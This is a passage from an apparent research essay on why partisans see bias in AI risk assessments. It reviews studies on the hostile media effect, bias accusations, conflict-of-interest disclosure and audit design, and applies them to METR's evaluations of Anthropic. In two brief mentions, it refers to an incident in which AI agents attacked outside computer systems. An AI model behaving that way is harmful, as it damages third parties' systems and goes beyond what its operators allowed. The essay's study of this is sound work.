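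The managers and union members had each seen the article as hostile, yet both groups overestimated how much the public agreed with them. A Gallup poll shortly before the settlement found that 55 per cent of Americans backed the strikers and 27 per cent backed the company. The union members guessed that about 69 per cent supported the strike, and the managers guessed that about 51 per cent opposed it.

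If AI partisans are similar, a campaigner could think the news is full of industry propaganda and also that nearly everyone wants AI stopped. People with little interest in AI would be more likely to infer public opinion from the apparent slant of the coverage. A newspaper that made METR's findings sound frightening could persuade these readers that most people were frightened, whatever they thought of the findings.

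### When the bias helps one's own side

Most people say they want neutral institutions, even when a bias would benefit them. *When do we care about political neutrality* (Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2018) tested whether people act on this in three studies with 886 participants.

In the first, 346 Israelis read an article about Benjamin Netanyahu, said whether it was biased, and then decided, as if they were its editor, whether to approve it or demand a correction. Among left-wing and right-wing voters, 49 per cent of those who saw a bias against their side demanded a correction, compared with 21 per cent of those who saw a bias in its favour and 6 per cent of those who saw none.

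The second study used a real accusation, made by a former Facebook worker in May 2016, that staff had suppressed news of interest to conservatives. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan asked 196 Americans to suppose this was true. Most liberals and most conservatives agreed that it would be political bias. But on a seven-point scale of seriousness, the conservatives who called it bias gave it an average of 5.2, while the liberals who did so gave it 3.8. Three-quarters of those liberals still thought Facebook should change how it selected news, so people do not always excuse a bias that helps them.

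In the third study, the researchers randomly assigned 344 Israelis to read an article that clearly favoured Netanyahu or one that clearly opposed him. Of the partisans who saw a bias against their side, 50.5 per cent demanded a correction, compared with 15.8 per cent of those who saw a bias in its favour and 12.5 per cent of those who saw no bias.

These percentages group people by the bias they reported, which the researchers did not assign. Comparing responses by article is fairer and shows a smaller but still substantial difference. Thirty-one per cent of left-wing voters and 13 per cent of right-wing voters wanted the pro-Netanyahu article corrected. For the anti-Netanyahu article, the figures were 25 per cent on the left and 55 per cent on the right. All three studies used online volunteers, and nobody had a real article to correct.

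The results suggest that people who demand stricter rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest may object mainly to the biases that hurt their own side. Someone who wants AI slowed down may care a lot about METR staff's friendships with people at Anthropic, but little about whether those staff joined because they fear AI. Someone who wants AI sped up may have the opposite priorities. Both could be describing real problems, but each is likely to push for rules that address only one of them. Critics who object to a bias that helps their own side therefore deserve particular attention.

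### Accusations by leaders

Many people first hear of an evaluator when a politician attacks it. The politician's complaint may be sincere, but Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan also note a strategic motive, to make the source's future criticism less believable. The tactic can benefit politicians. EGAP's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* summarises experiments in which politicians who dismissed a scandal as misinformation had much more support than those who stayed silent.

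The early evidence that such attacks change perceptions came from American elections. Watts and three colleagues (1999) linked conservative politicians' complaints to a growing belief that the media were liberal, and argued that the coverage did not justify this belief. But Van Erkel and Soontjens point out that other researchers found more favourable coverage of Bill Clinton in the 1992 campaign, so voters may partly have been noticing a real slant.

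Experiments avoid this problem. In *Politicians and the News Media* (2010), Smith gave participants news articles about elected officials, and some also read an attack on the source. According to Van Erkel and Soontjens, John McCain's claim that the *Los Angeles Times* had a liberal bias made people see the paper as more liberal, and Barack Obama's claim of a conservative bias had the opposite effect. The claims had these effects whatever the article said, but only on people who already shared the accuser's politics.

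Van Erkel and Soontjens found the same limit in Belgium. They showed 276 of the 344 people in their experiment an invented tweet attacking the Flemish public broadcaster, attributed to the party the person liked most or the one they liked least. Participants rated the broadcaster from 0 (it disadvantages my party) to 10 (it favours my party). Those who saw no tweet averaged 4.5, and those who saw their favourite party accuse the broadcaster of bias averaged 4.1. The same accusation from their least-liked party had no significant effect, and neither did accusations of inaccuracy from either party.

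Trust in the broadcaster did not fall either, which is surprising if people trust biased sources less. One tweet may be too little to damage trust in a familiar institution, and with only about 70 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. *Populist attitudes and politicians’ disinformation accusations* (2022), a larger experiment with 1,330 participants, found that accusations of disinformation reduced trust in the accused outlet but hardly changed trust in the accusing politician.

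A Dutch experiment suggests that the content does matter. In Gravesteijn's *When bias accusations hit and when they miss* (2026), more than 1,600 people read a public broadcaster's article on the country's nitrogen crisis. Some read a balanced version and others a version that favoured either farmers or environmentalists, with or without an accusation of bias. The accusation made the balanced article seem more biased but made little difference to the slanted ones, because readers could recognise the slant without it.

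An accusation of bias seems to do the most damage when it is false, which is bad news for fair evaluators. The accuser in Gravesteijn's experiment was anonymous, and a well-known leader might have had more influence. Smith's results are harder to reconcile with Gravesteijn's, but the two experiments used different accusers, newspapers and countries. The safest conclusion is that accusations can make even-handed reports seem biased, mainly to people who like the accuser.

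By that reasoning, the attacks on "doomers" in September 2026 would have affected Trump's supporters most and his opponents very little. METR is also much less familiar to the public than a national broadcaster. An accusation may be the first thing many people learn about METR, so they would have no good experience of it to weigh against the attack.

### Five predictions about AI assessments

If these findings apply to AI, the following should happen when people read an evaluator's report:

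1. People who want AI slowed down and people who want it sped up will each see the same balanced METR assessment as less favourable to their own side than the other camp does. A large study that found no difference, or a difference the other way, would refute this.
2. People who think METR is alarmist will change their minds more after "safe" than after an equally well-supported "unsafe", and people who think it is captured will do the reverse. Equal shifts in the odds after both verdicts would refute this.
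3. A warning will persuade supporters of fast development more if it comes from an evaluator who shares their goal than if METR gives the same warning. The prediction fails if the evaluator's goal makes no difference.
4. An accusation of bias by a political leader will make a balanced assessment look more biased to the leader's supporters, but not to opponents, and will have little effect on how people see an obviously slanted one. It would be wrong if opponents reacted as strongly as supporters, or if the slanted assessment suffered as much as the balanced one.
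5. After learning that an evaluator hid a conflict of interest, people will demand a correction more often if the report's conclusion hurts their side. Equal demands from both camps, whichever way the report leaned, would refute this.

The first prediction has the most evidence behind it, from dozens of experiments on other topics. The second is the most likely to fail, because it assumes that people reason somewhat like the readers in the table, and the people who argued with ChatGPT may have been doing something quite different.

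### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have attributed the same AI evaluation to different organisations and measured how biased each side thought it was. Related surveys have asked whom people trust. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* asked 2,000 American adults which kinds of organisation they would trust to manage powerful AI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 30 per cent trusted the government more to decide whether a model was safe, 14 per cent trusted Anthropic more and 56 per cent had no opinion. But people who say they trust an organisation may still dislike what it reports.

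An experimenter could copy the method of Burnitt and colleagues, who avoided deceiving anyone by choosing a conclusion that two organisations really shared. METR and Anthropic share at least two. Both concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July 2026 was low. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, in an assessment whose conclusions Anthropic has said it broadly accepts. The first finding is reassuring and the second more worrying, and the experimenter could truthfully attribute each to either organisation.

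The experimenter would recruit people from groups that campaign for slower or faster AI development, and randomly give each person one finding under one name. Two camps, two findings and two names would make eight groups. Before and after reading, participants would say how likely they thought the company's AI was to cause serious harm. After reading, they would also rate the report's bias on a nine-point scale, guess how the report would affect an undecided reader, and say where they thought it stood on AI policy. That last answer would help separate people who misperceive the report's position from people who judge bias by different standards.

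The number of participants depends on how small an effect the experimenter wants to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g² ≈ 15.7 / g²

people. If the gap between the camps is as large as Krismer's average of g = 0.67, about 35 people per group are enough, or 280 in all. For a small gap of g = 0.2, the experimenter would need about 390 per group, or 3,120 in all.

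Testing whether the name on the report changes the gap between the camps is harder, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own sampling error. Suppose the camps differed by 0.67 when the report came from METR and by 0.47 when it came from Anthropic. Detecting that change of 0.2 for a single finding would take about 780 people in each of four groups.

Few Americans think AI is developing too slowly, so finding 1,560 of them among the general public would require screening nearly 20,000 people. Members of campaign groups would be easier to find, but they are unusually committed, so the results would not apply to everyone who leans toward their view.

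METR and Anthropic are also an imperfect pair because some people think they are practically the same organisation, so changing the name would have little effect on them. Testing the third prediction would require an evaluator known to favour fast development. The experimenter would probably have to invent one and tell participants afterwards that it was fictional, as Van Erkel and Soontjens did with their tweets.

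The experiment would need a third group of readers, with no strong views on AI, to rate the same reports with no name attached. The Beirut study showed that such ratings cannot prove a report is fair. But if these readers placed a report far from the middle, it would be a poor test of whether partisans see bias in balanced work.

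## What communicators can do to be believed by both sides

Few experiments have tested how to warn people about AI, so most of the evidence on what communicators should do comes from research on courts, climate change and official statistics. Moving towards the middle probably won't work. In the standards model from earlier, each camp thinks a fair report would lean its own way, so moving closer to one camp's standard takes a communicator further from the other's. Communicators may do better to try to increase each camp's trust in them.

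### Statements against interest

In 1966, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams presented arguments for tougher or more lenient courts as coming from either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for leniency, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for tougher courts. This fits the discounting calculation, in which readers learn most from a message the speaker would seldom send.

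In 1978, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken distinguished two reasons why listeners may suspect a speaker of bias. They may think the speaker's background has given them a one-sided view of the facts (knowledge bias), or that the speaker knows the facts but is telling the audience what it wants to hear (reporting bias). Students read a speech in which a political candidate accused a large company of polluting a river. The speech convinced them more when the candidate had a business background and was addressing the company's supporters than when the candidate was an environmentalist addressing environmentalists. Students still thought speakers were sincere when they said what their background suggested, but considered their view of the world biased.

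People who defend AI researchers, as Alexander does, mostly argue that the researchers are sincere. That answers a charge of reporting bias, but it doesn't reassure someone who thinks years among like-minded people have given the researchers a one-sided view.

Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) summarise later research as showing that people find a source more trustworthy, and its message more valid, when it takes a position against its own interest. Neither of the early experiments compared opposing partisans, but Benegal and Scruggs (2018) came closer. They corrected false claims about the scientific consensus on climate change and found that corrections from Republicans worked best.

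With AI, it is hard to tell what counts as a statement against interest, because that depends on what the audience expects the speaker to want. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), only 9 per cent of Americans thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought the companies had designed them mainly to benefit themselves. To those 43 per cent, even a warning about AI from the head of an AI company, such as Amodei, may sound like what a self-interested company would say.

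The messaging firm Engagious found signs of this in focus groups in July 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found it fairly convincing that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did, but conservatives did not.

A real statement against interest would be a warning from someone like David Sacks, for people who want faster development, or reassurance from someone like Jacob Coxon, for people who want AI slowed down. Neither can make such a statement on demand, because it works only if the evidence has honestly led the speaker to that view. Audiences can also explain it away, as Musk did with Coxon's resignation.

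### Uncertainty and admitted mistakes

Communicators on either side can say how unsure they are. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people to test how this affects trust. Participants read facts such as an unemployment figure, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. A vague statement that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more.

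Hedging can sound evasive, as people often object, but mainly when it is vague. "AI could be catastrophic" commits the speaker to almost nothing. "I put the chance at 10 per cent, and anything from 2 to 30 would not surprise me" is just as uncertain, but a critic can argue with it. METR similarly gave a range with its estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

These experiments show that giving a range does little to reduce trust, but they don't show that it increases trust. They also used official statistics, where the uncertainty comes from measurement, whereas an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is mostly judgement. A very wide range might make people wonder whether the speaker knows anything at all. Caveats can also give partisans more to object to, as with the word "yet" in the earlier news story example.

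The evidence on admitting limits is more encouraging. Koetke and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 2,034 people, on medicine, psychology and climate science. When they described a scientist as intellectually humble, meaning willing to recognise the limits of their knowledge and to change their mind, people trusted the scientist more and were more likely to believe the research. However, most participants read someone else's description of the scientist, so a communicator who announces their own humility may not make the same impression.

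Lawyers have a more practical version, which is to reveal the bad news about their own case before the other side does. The psychologist Kipling Williams tested this on mock jurors. According to Purdue News, jurors tend to conclude that the news can't be so bad if the lawyer is willing to mention it. This could mislead them if the news really is bad, so a communicator who admits a flaw should also say how much it matters. Jurors are supposed to be undecided, so these studies are better evidence about neutral readers than about opponents.

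Candour may earn some respect from a critic without changing the critic's mind. METR disclosed its staff's social ties, and Gyges used the disclosure against it but also praised its candour.

### Policy advice and party politics

Scientists often worry that recommending a policy will damage their credibility. In 2017, Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist. Some versions only reported a finding, while others urged action or backed a particular policy. Participants rated the scientist significantly less credible only when he called for more nuclear power. This is somewhat reassuring for communicators who favour rules for AI, but one exception among a handful of posts suggests that the choice of policy matters. A call to halt AI development might also reduce credibility.

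Showing a party allegiance is riskier. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) had 1,704 Americans each rate the credibility of five invented scientists from 0 to 10. The profiles varied at random in gender, field, seniority and university, and each included a Twitter biography and a real tweet that signalled the scientist's politics. The table shows the change in credibility compared with a politically neutral scientist.

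| Scientist's politics | All participants | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | little change | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | little change | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

A scientist who shows a moderate partisan allegiance gains at most 3 per cent in credibility with their own side and loses at least 16 per cent with the other. Strong partisans can lose credibility even with their own side, as the strongly Republican scientist did. The result held in a second sample of 2,000 people.

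The tweets were on different subjects (the strong Republican's seems to have been about medicine), so participants may have been reacting partly to what a scientist claimed and not only to the scientist's party. But Alabrese and colleagues also showed 135 journalists the biographies without the tweets, and the journalists rated the strong Republican 33 per cent less credible than the neutral scientist. They rated the strong Democrat only 5 per cent less credible, probably because 62 per cent of them were liberals.

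Scientists often advise each other to stick to their own field, and the 128 whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed thought it more acceptable for scientists to express political opinions within their own field. But the public found scientists no more or less credible when their field matched the subject of the tweet. Keeping quiet about party doesn't fully protect a scientist's credibility either. In another task, Republicans rated economists as less credible for merely sharing research whose conclusions did not suit them.

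The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In a study of 4,260 Americans, Zhang (2023) told some of them about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to ask for its articles on COVID-19 vaccines, while Biden supporters' trust hardly rose. The experiment with invented scientists also found that trust fell much more on one side than it rose on the other.

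Politicians' names can have a similar effect on opinions about AI. In June 2026, Verasight asked 1,690 adults about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. It told a randomly chosen half of them that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Among Republicans, support was 59 per cent without his name and 48 per cent with it. The margin of error on that difference is probably about 10 points, so the true effect could be very small or about twice as large. The question was also about a policy, not a warning about risk.

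This evidence suggests that AI communicators should keep party politics out of their public profiles. Walter and colleagues found that ideology explained very little of how Americans rated AI scientists in 2025, so a communicator who advertises a party could create a division that hardly exists yet. AI communicators may therefore have more to lose than climate scientists do.

It is less clear how communicators should handle other allegiances. In the dispute over METR, the damaging label was "effective altruist", and nobody seems to have tested what happens when a communicator's biography includes it. Omitting a tie to an AI company or a campaign, unlike omitting an opinion on abortion, deprives readers of information about AI, and critics who discover the tie later will have a stronger complaint than before.

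### Neutral wording and false balance

In the largest test of neutral wording, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 24 language models answer 30 political questions on subjects such as the death penalty and school vouchers. Then 10,007 Americans compared pairs of anonymous answers and judged which way they leaned, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

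Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Democrats and Republicans both thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Republicans saw the stronger slant, which fits the relative hostile media effect. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the new answers acknowledged uncertainty, used words such as "complex" and "balance", and gave strong arguments from both sides. People saw less slant in these answers, particularly Republicans, and were more inclined to trust them.

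If neutral wording won over Republicans, it does not seem to have annoyed Democrats in the process. In Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest for quality, even above answers that leaned their own way. This is surprising if the standards model is right. The ratings alone can't show what caused what, since people may call an answer neutral because they like it. The experiment with neutral instructions is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the wording themselves.

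For a communicator, this probably means giving the best argument on each side before drawing a conclusion, and avoiding words that only one camp uses. The research applies imperfectly to AI risk because it used questions on which people disagree about values, whereas whether an AI system could escape human control is largely a question of fact. Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea", and that even a matter-of-fact tone might strike people as biased.

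Neutral wording can also misrepresent the evidence. In February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and Gemini's response left the answer to the individual. Hall uses the episode to argue that a system should present both sides when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on values, and state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming.

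False balance can mislead people even when they have the correct numbers. In 2016, Koehler told people how many economists agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some also read one comment from each side, which made them worse at distinguishing questions on which economists mostly agreed from those on which economists were divided.

Whether quoting both sides is misleading depends on the claim. Experts disagree about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, so quoting both sides is fair, provided the communicator also says how common each view is. There is no similar disagreement about whether AI agents attacked outside computer systems in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, so describing the attacks as one side's opinion would be inaccurate, even if it made the communicator sound moderate.

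### Who delivers the warning

A clean test of messengers would give everyone the same warning and change only the speaker. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment that came close. Meijuan Zhang showed 635 Chinese adults a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. The public release contains the raw data but not the findings. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about American partisans, whose disputes over AI are different.

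Other tests varied both the message and the speaker. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which 111 AI experts each read one of four texts, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner or the magazine *WIRED*. The experts liked Russell's best, but no text clearly changed their views. With about 28 people per text, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.75 standard deviations, which is larger than the average hostile media effect, so they could easily have missed a modest influence.

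In January 2026, almost 6,200 Americans read quotations about AI for the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo that people who build AI should cultivate moral discernment, and 44 per cent agreed with Republican Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Some of that gap may exist because the Pope is a better messenger than a senator, but his statement was also much easier to agree with.

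Surveys of whom people trust are useful but indirect evidence of what makes communicators believable. In a survey by Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody for such guidance.

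Describing a real incident may matter more than choosing the right messenger. In August 2026, after conservatives had dismissed warnings from company heads, Engagious replaced them with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a sizable effect and says catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering. But it gives no sample size and had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script at the same time, for instance by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have helped by itself.

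The subject of a warning also matters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least. But the test measured what moves people, not what they believe. Someone who thinks extinction is the main danger but talks only about jobs, because that message tests better, is hiding the view that matters most to them.

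Nobody has yet shown that any of these messages persuades committed opponents, and one small study suggests that familiarity with the subject makes people harder to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to come and was already worried, so the results are better evidence of how to reach interested newcomers than of how to persuade sceptics.

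### How METR reported an awkward result

METR faced several of these choices in July 2025, when it published an experiment on 16 experienced software developers. The developers expected AI tools to cut their task time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use them, and still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. In its account of how it reported the result, METR (2025) explains that many of its researchers think AI is advancing quickly and worry that humanity is unprepared. They feared readers would conclude that AI was useless.

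METR considered leading with the finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them, because the evidence for it was statistically stronger and it seemed more likely to hold for other developers and later models. But METR decided that this framing did not do justice to the slowdown it had measured, which was in some tension with its own earlier work. The staff also recognised that they might be overestimating AI's abilities themselves, in which case playing down the slowdown would lead readers to make the same mistake.

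They therefore put "AI slows down" in the title of the main graph and added as much context as would fit, such as the developers' experience and the size of the projects. They expected the graph to circulate without the paper, so a caveat on page 20 would not reach most viewers. METR had learned this from its research on time horizons, which measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete take humans. Many readers thought the results covered every kind of task, but METR meant only software tasks that a computer can score. The time-horizon paper discussed this at length, but METR wished it had been clearer in the blog post.

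People continued to misread time horizons anyway. In January 2026, one of the main authors published a list of the method's limitations on METR's website, explaining that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently and that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026).

METR's finding that AI made programmers slower is close to a statement against interest, because an organisation that wanted to frighten people about AI would be unlikely to announce it. But nobody measured whether the announcement made METR more believable to people who think it is alarmist, and a year later critics were calling it alarmist.

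METR's decision is more useful as an answer to the objection that communicators who try to look neutral will end up biased. Suppose a researcher has 40 findings about a model, 30 worrying and 10 reassuring. Reporting ten of each would look balanced, but readers would think the evidence was evenly divided when three-quarters of it was worrying. If readers knew that researchers did this, they would also have less reason to believe a report that really was balanced. METR says it generally puts accuracy ahead of influence. A communicator can safely adjust tone, order and explanation for a hostile audience, but not the choice of findings.

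### The practices ranked

This ranking is based mostly on controlled experiments that measured how people on the other side reacted. Avoiding policy advice is not on the list because the experiment by Kotcher and colleagues suggests that most such advice does little harm.

| Rank | Practice | Best evidence | Effect on opponents | Transfer to AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep party politics out of a public profile | Two experiments with 3,704 people, and the *Nature* study | Avoids a loss of credibility of 16 to 60% | Good for parties, untested for labels such as "effective altruist" |
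| 2 | Use neutral wording and give both sides' best arguments | Ratings by 10,007 people | Less perceived slant, especially among Republicans | Fair, but the questions were about values |
| 3 | Report findings that go against one's own side | Experiments since 1966 | Worked for corrections about climate change | Fair, but company heads' warnings did not convince conservatives |
| 4 | State uncertainty as a numerical range | Five experiments with 5,780 people | Costs little trust, with no sign of winning opponents over | Fair for measurements, doubtful for guesses about catastrophe |
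| 5 | Admit limits and mistakes early | Five studies with 2,034 people, and mock juries | Unclear | Plausible but untested |
| 6 | Choose a trusted messenger or describe a real incident | Polls and focus groups | Some conservatives responded to the incident | Direct, but the evidence is weak |

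## What evaluating organisations can do

An evaluator could follow every practice in that table and still face questions about who chose it, who pays it and what the company made it leave out. Better wording won't answer those questions, but changing how evaluators are chosen, how they are paid and what they can publish might. Such changes could make an assessment less biased, make opponents more willing to believe it, or both.

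### How disclosure can make advice worse

AEF-1 and METR's policy rely heavily on disclosing conflicts of interest, so that readers who know about a tie can discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this idea with jars of coins and found that disclosure could leave people worse off. Cain's thesis, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail.

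The experimenters randomly made 147 students either advisers or estimators, who had to guess how much money was in each jar. Advisers could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, so they had good reason to use the value their adviser suggested. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others were paid more when their estimator guessed too high. Some of the estimators saw a note in bold type disclosing this conflict of interest, and others did not.

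| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Distance between suggestion and estimator's guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their suggestions more than twice as much when estimators knew about the conflict. Estimators moved further away from those suggestions, but not enough to offset the extra inflation. The drop in estimators' earnings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .052).

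Most students underestimated the jars, so inflated advice sometimes happened to be close to the truth. A second experiment, in which 261 people worked on the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, avoided this problem. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

Advisers may exaggerate because they expect readers to discount what they say. They may also feel that having warned readers makes biased advice fair, which the researchers call moral licensing. In a follow-up study, participants considered misleading someone less unethical after disclosing the conflict.

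Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on people to follow the advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers gained if someone chose the worse of two prize draws. When advisers recommended the worse draw, 52 per cent of people followed the advice if they didn't know about the adviser's interest, and 81 per cent did if the adviser disclosed it. People who were told trusted the advice less but felt awkward about refusing it. The pressure was weaker when they chose in private or learned of the conflict from someone else, so it should have little effect on people reading a METR report at home.

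The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to METR, because advisers in these experiments earned money directly from other people's mistakes and METR's staff do not. But the experiments in which disclosure helped are also open to doubt. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that many of them made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. An evaluator's bias would be subtler, and readers would have little idea how much to discount its findings.

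### Ties that evaluators can avoid

Disclosure works better when advisers can refuse a conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested this with advisers who helped other people estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. When the advisers could not avoid a conflict, disclosure again made their advice worse, raising the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. Another 101 advisers could choose between a payment that rewarded accuracy and one that rewarded exaggeration. Of those who could keep their choice secret, 63 per cent chose the payment for exaggeration, compared with 33 per cent of those who had to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of people who ended up with an accurate estimate rose from 14 to 35 per cent.

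When advisers had to disclose whether they had accepted or refused the conflict, people also trusted the advice more if the adviser had refused it, rating their trust at 3.66 out of 5 compared with 3.06 if the adviser had accepted it. These people had no political stake in the number of dots, so the result shows how neutral readers might react, but not how METR's opponents would.

This suggests sorting an evaluator's ties by whether staff could give them up. A job negotiation with the company under assessment is avoidable, because the person can end the talks or leave the team. Sharing a building with AI company employees is also avoidable, though giving it up has drawbacks. Dependence on the company for access is unavoidable. METR would gain more from being able to report no avoidable ties than from describing them more fully.

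Readers also need something to compare a conflicted assessment with. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people discounted conflicted advice properly only under nearly ideal conditions, when they received unconflicted advice at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. This supports having several evaluators publish together, as the Forum's letter proposes.

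Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* concludes that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse even when advisers have reputations to protect, and may be unnecessary when they compete for clients. But AI evaluators compete mainly for invitations from companies, and a reputation for severity may not help them get invited.

### Who pays and who chooses: the Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to make outside inspection more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants have had to hire an outside auditor every year since 1996. As in most industries, the plant chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of an alternative, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

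They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them in a new scheme for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed in the old one. The new scheme had four parts:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of proper measurements;
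- engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of the readings;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Plants in the old scheme paid auditors about 24,000 rupees, less than it cost to take all the samples, so some auditors had probably been inventing numbers. The rechecks confirmed this. Auditors in the old scheme reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of these auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new scheme reduced such false readings by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Plants in the new scheme then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably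 because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

In Gujarat, several audit firms worked in both schemes at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants in the new scheme. The researchers got more honest reports without finding new auditors. This is encouraging for AI, where people usually excuse close ties by saying that few people can do the work.

The trial has limits as a model for AI. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the parts of the scheme together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Some auditors in the new scheme still seem to have altered their readings, since 39 per cent of their particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the rechecks. A college could also check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney a few days later, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance that a model will one day cause a catastrophe in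 that way. The trial is strong evidence that how auditors are paid and selected affects their actual bias, but it provides no evidence about trust, because the researchers didn't ask whether residents or plant owners believed the new audits.

### A common fund for AI assessments

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. Leading companies would pay perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. That is roughly $10 million to $50 million for a company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them from it. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period, and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

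The fund would copy only part of what the Gujarat researchers did. It would choose the assessors, but not at random, and nobody would recheck their work. Random assignment would be easy to add if enough qualified organisations existed. Rechecks are feasible for individual tests, though not for an overall judgement of risk. Bonuses for accuracy would be harder to copy, because without a true reading the fund could only reward evaluators for agreeing with each other, which would strengthen any bias they all shared.

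A fund would reduce actual bias most for evaluators who now sell their services to companies. METR takes no company money, so it would benefit mainly because Anthropic could no longer replace it with a more lenient evaluator. A fund could also reduce evaluators' dependence on donors with AI shares. But companies would still control what evaluators saw unless the fund could also set the terms of access.

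Opponents would probably find new reasons for suspicion. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should start the fund, which would worry people who think evaluators belong to the industry. The fund's income would also rise with spending on AI, so evaluators would benefit from growth in the industry they were meant to scrutinise. People who want faster development might object to Koivula's job at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. A legal levy and a board with members from both camps would address some of these objections, but nobody has tested whether either would increase trust.

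### Teams made up of opponents

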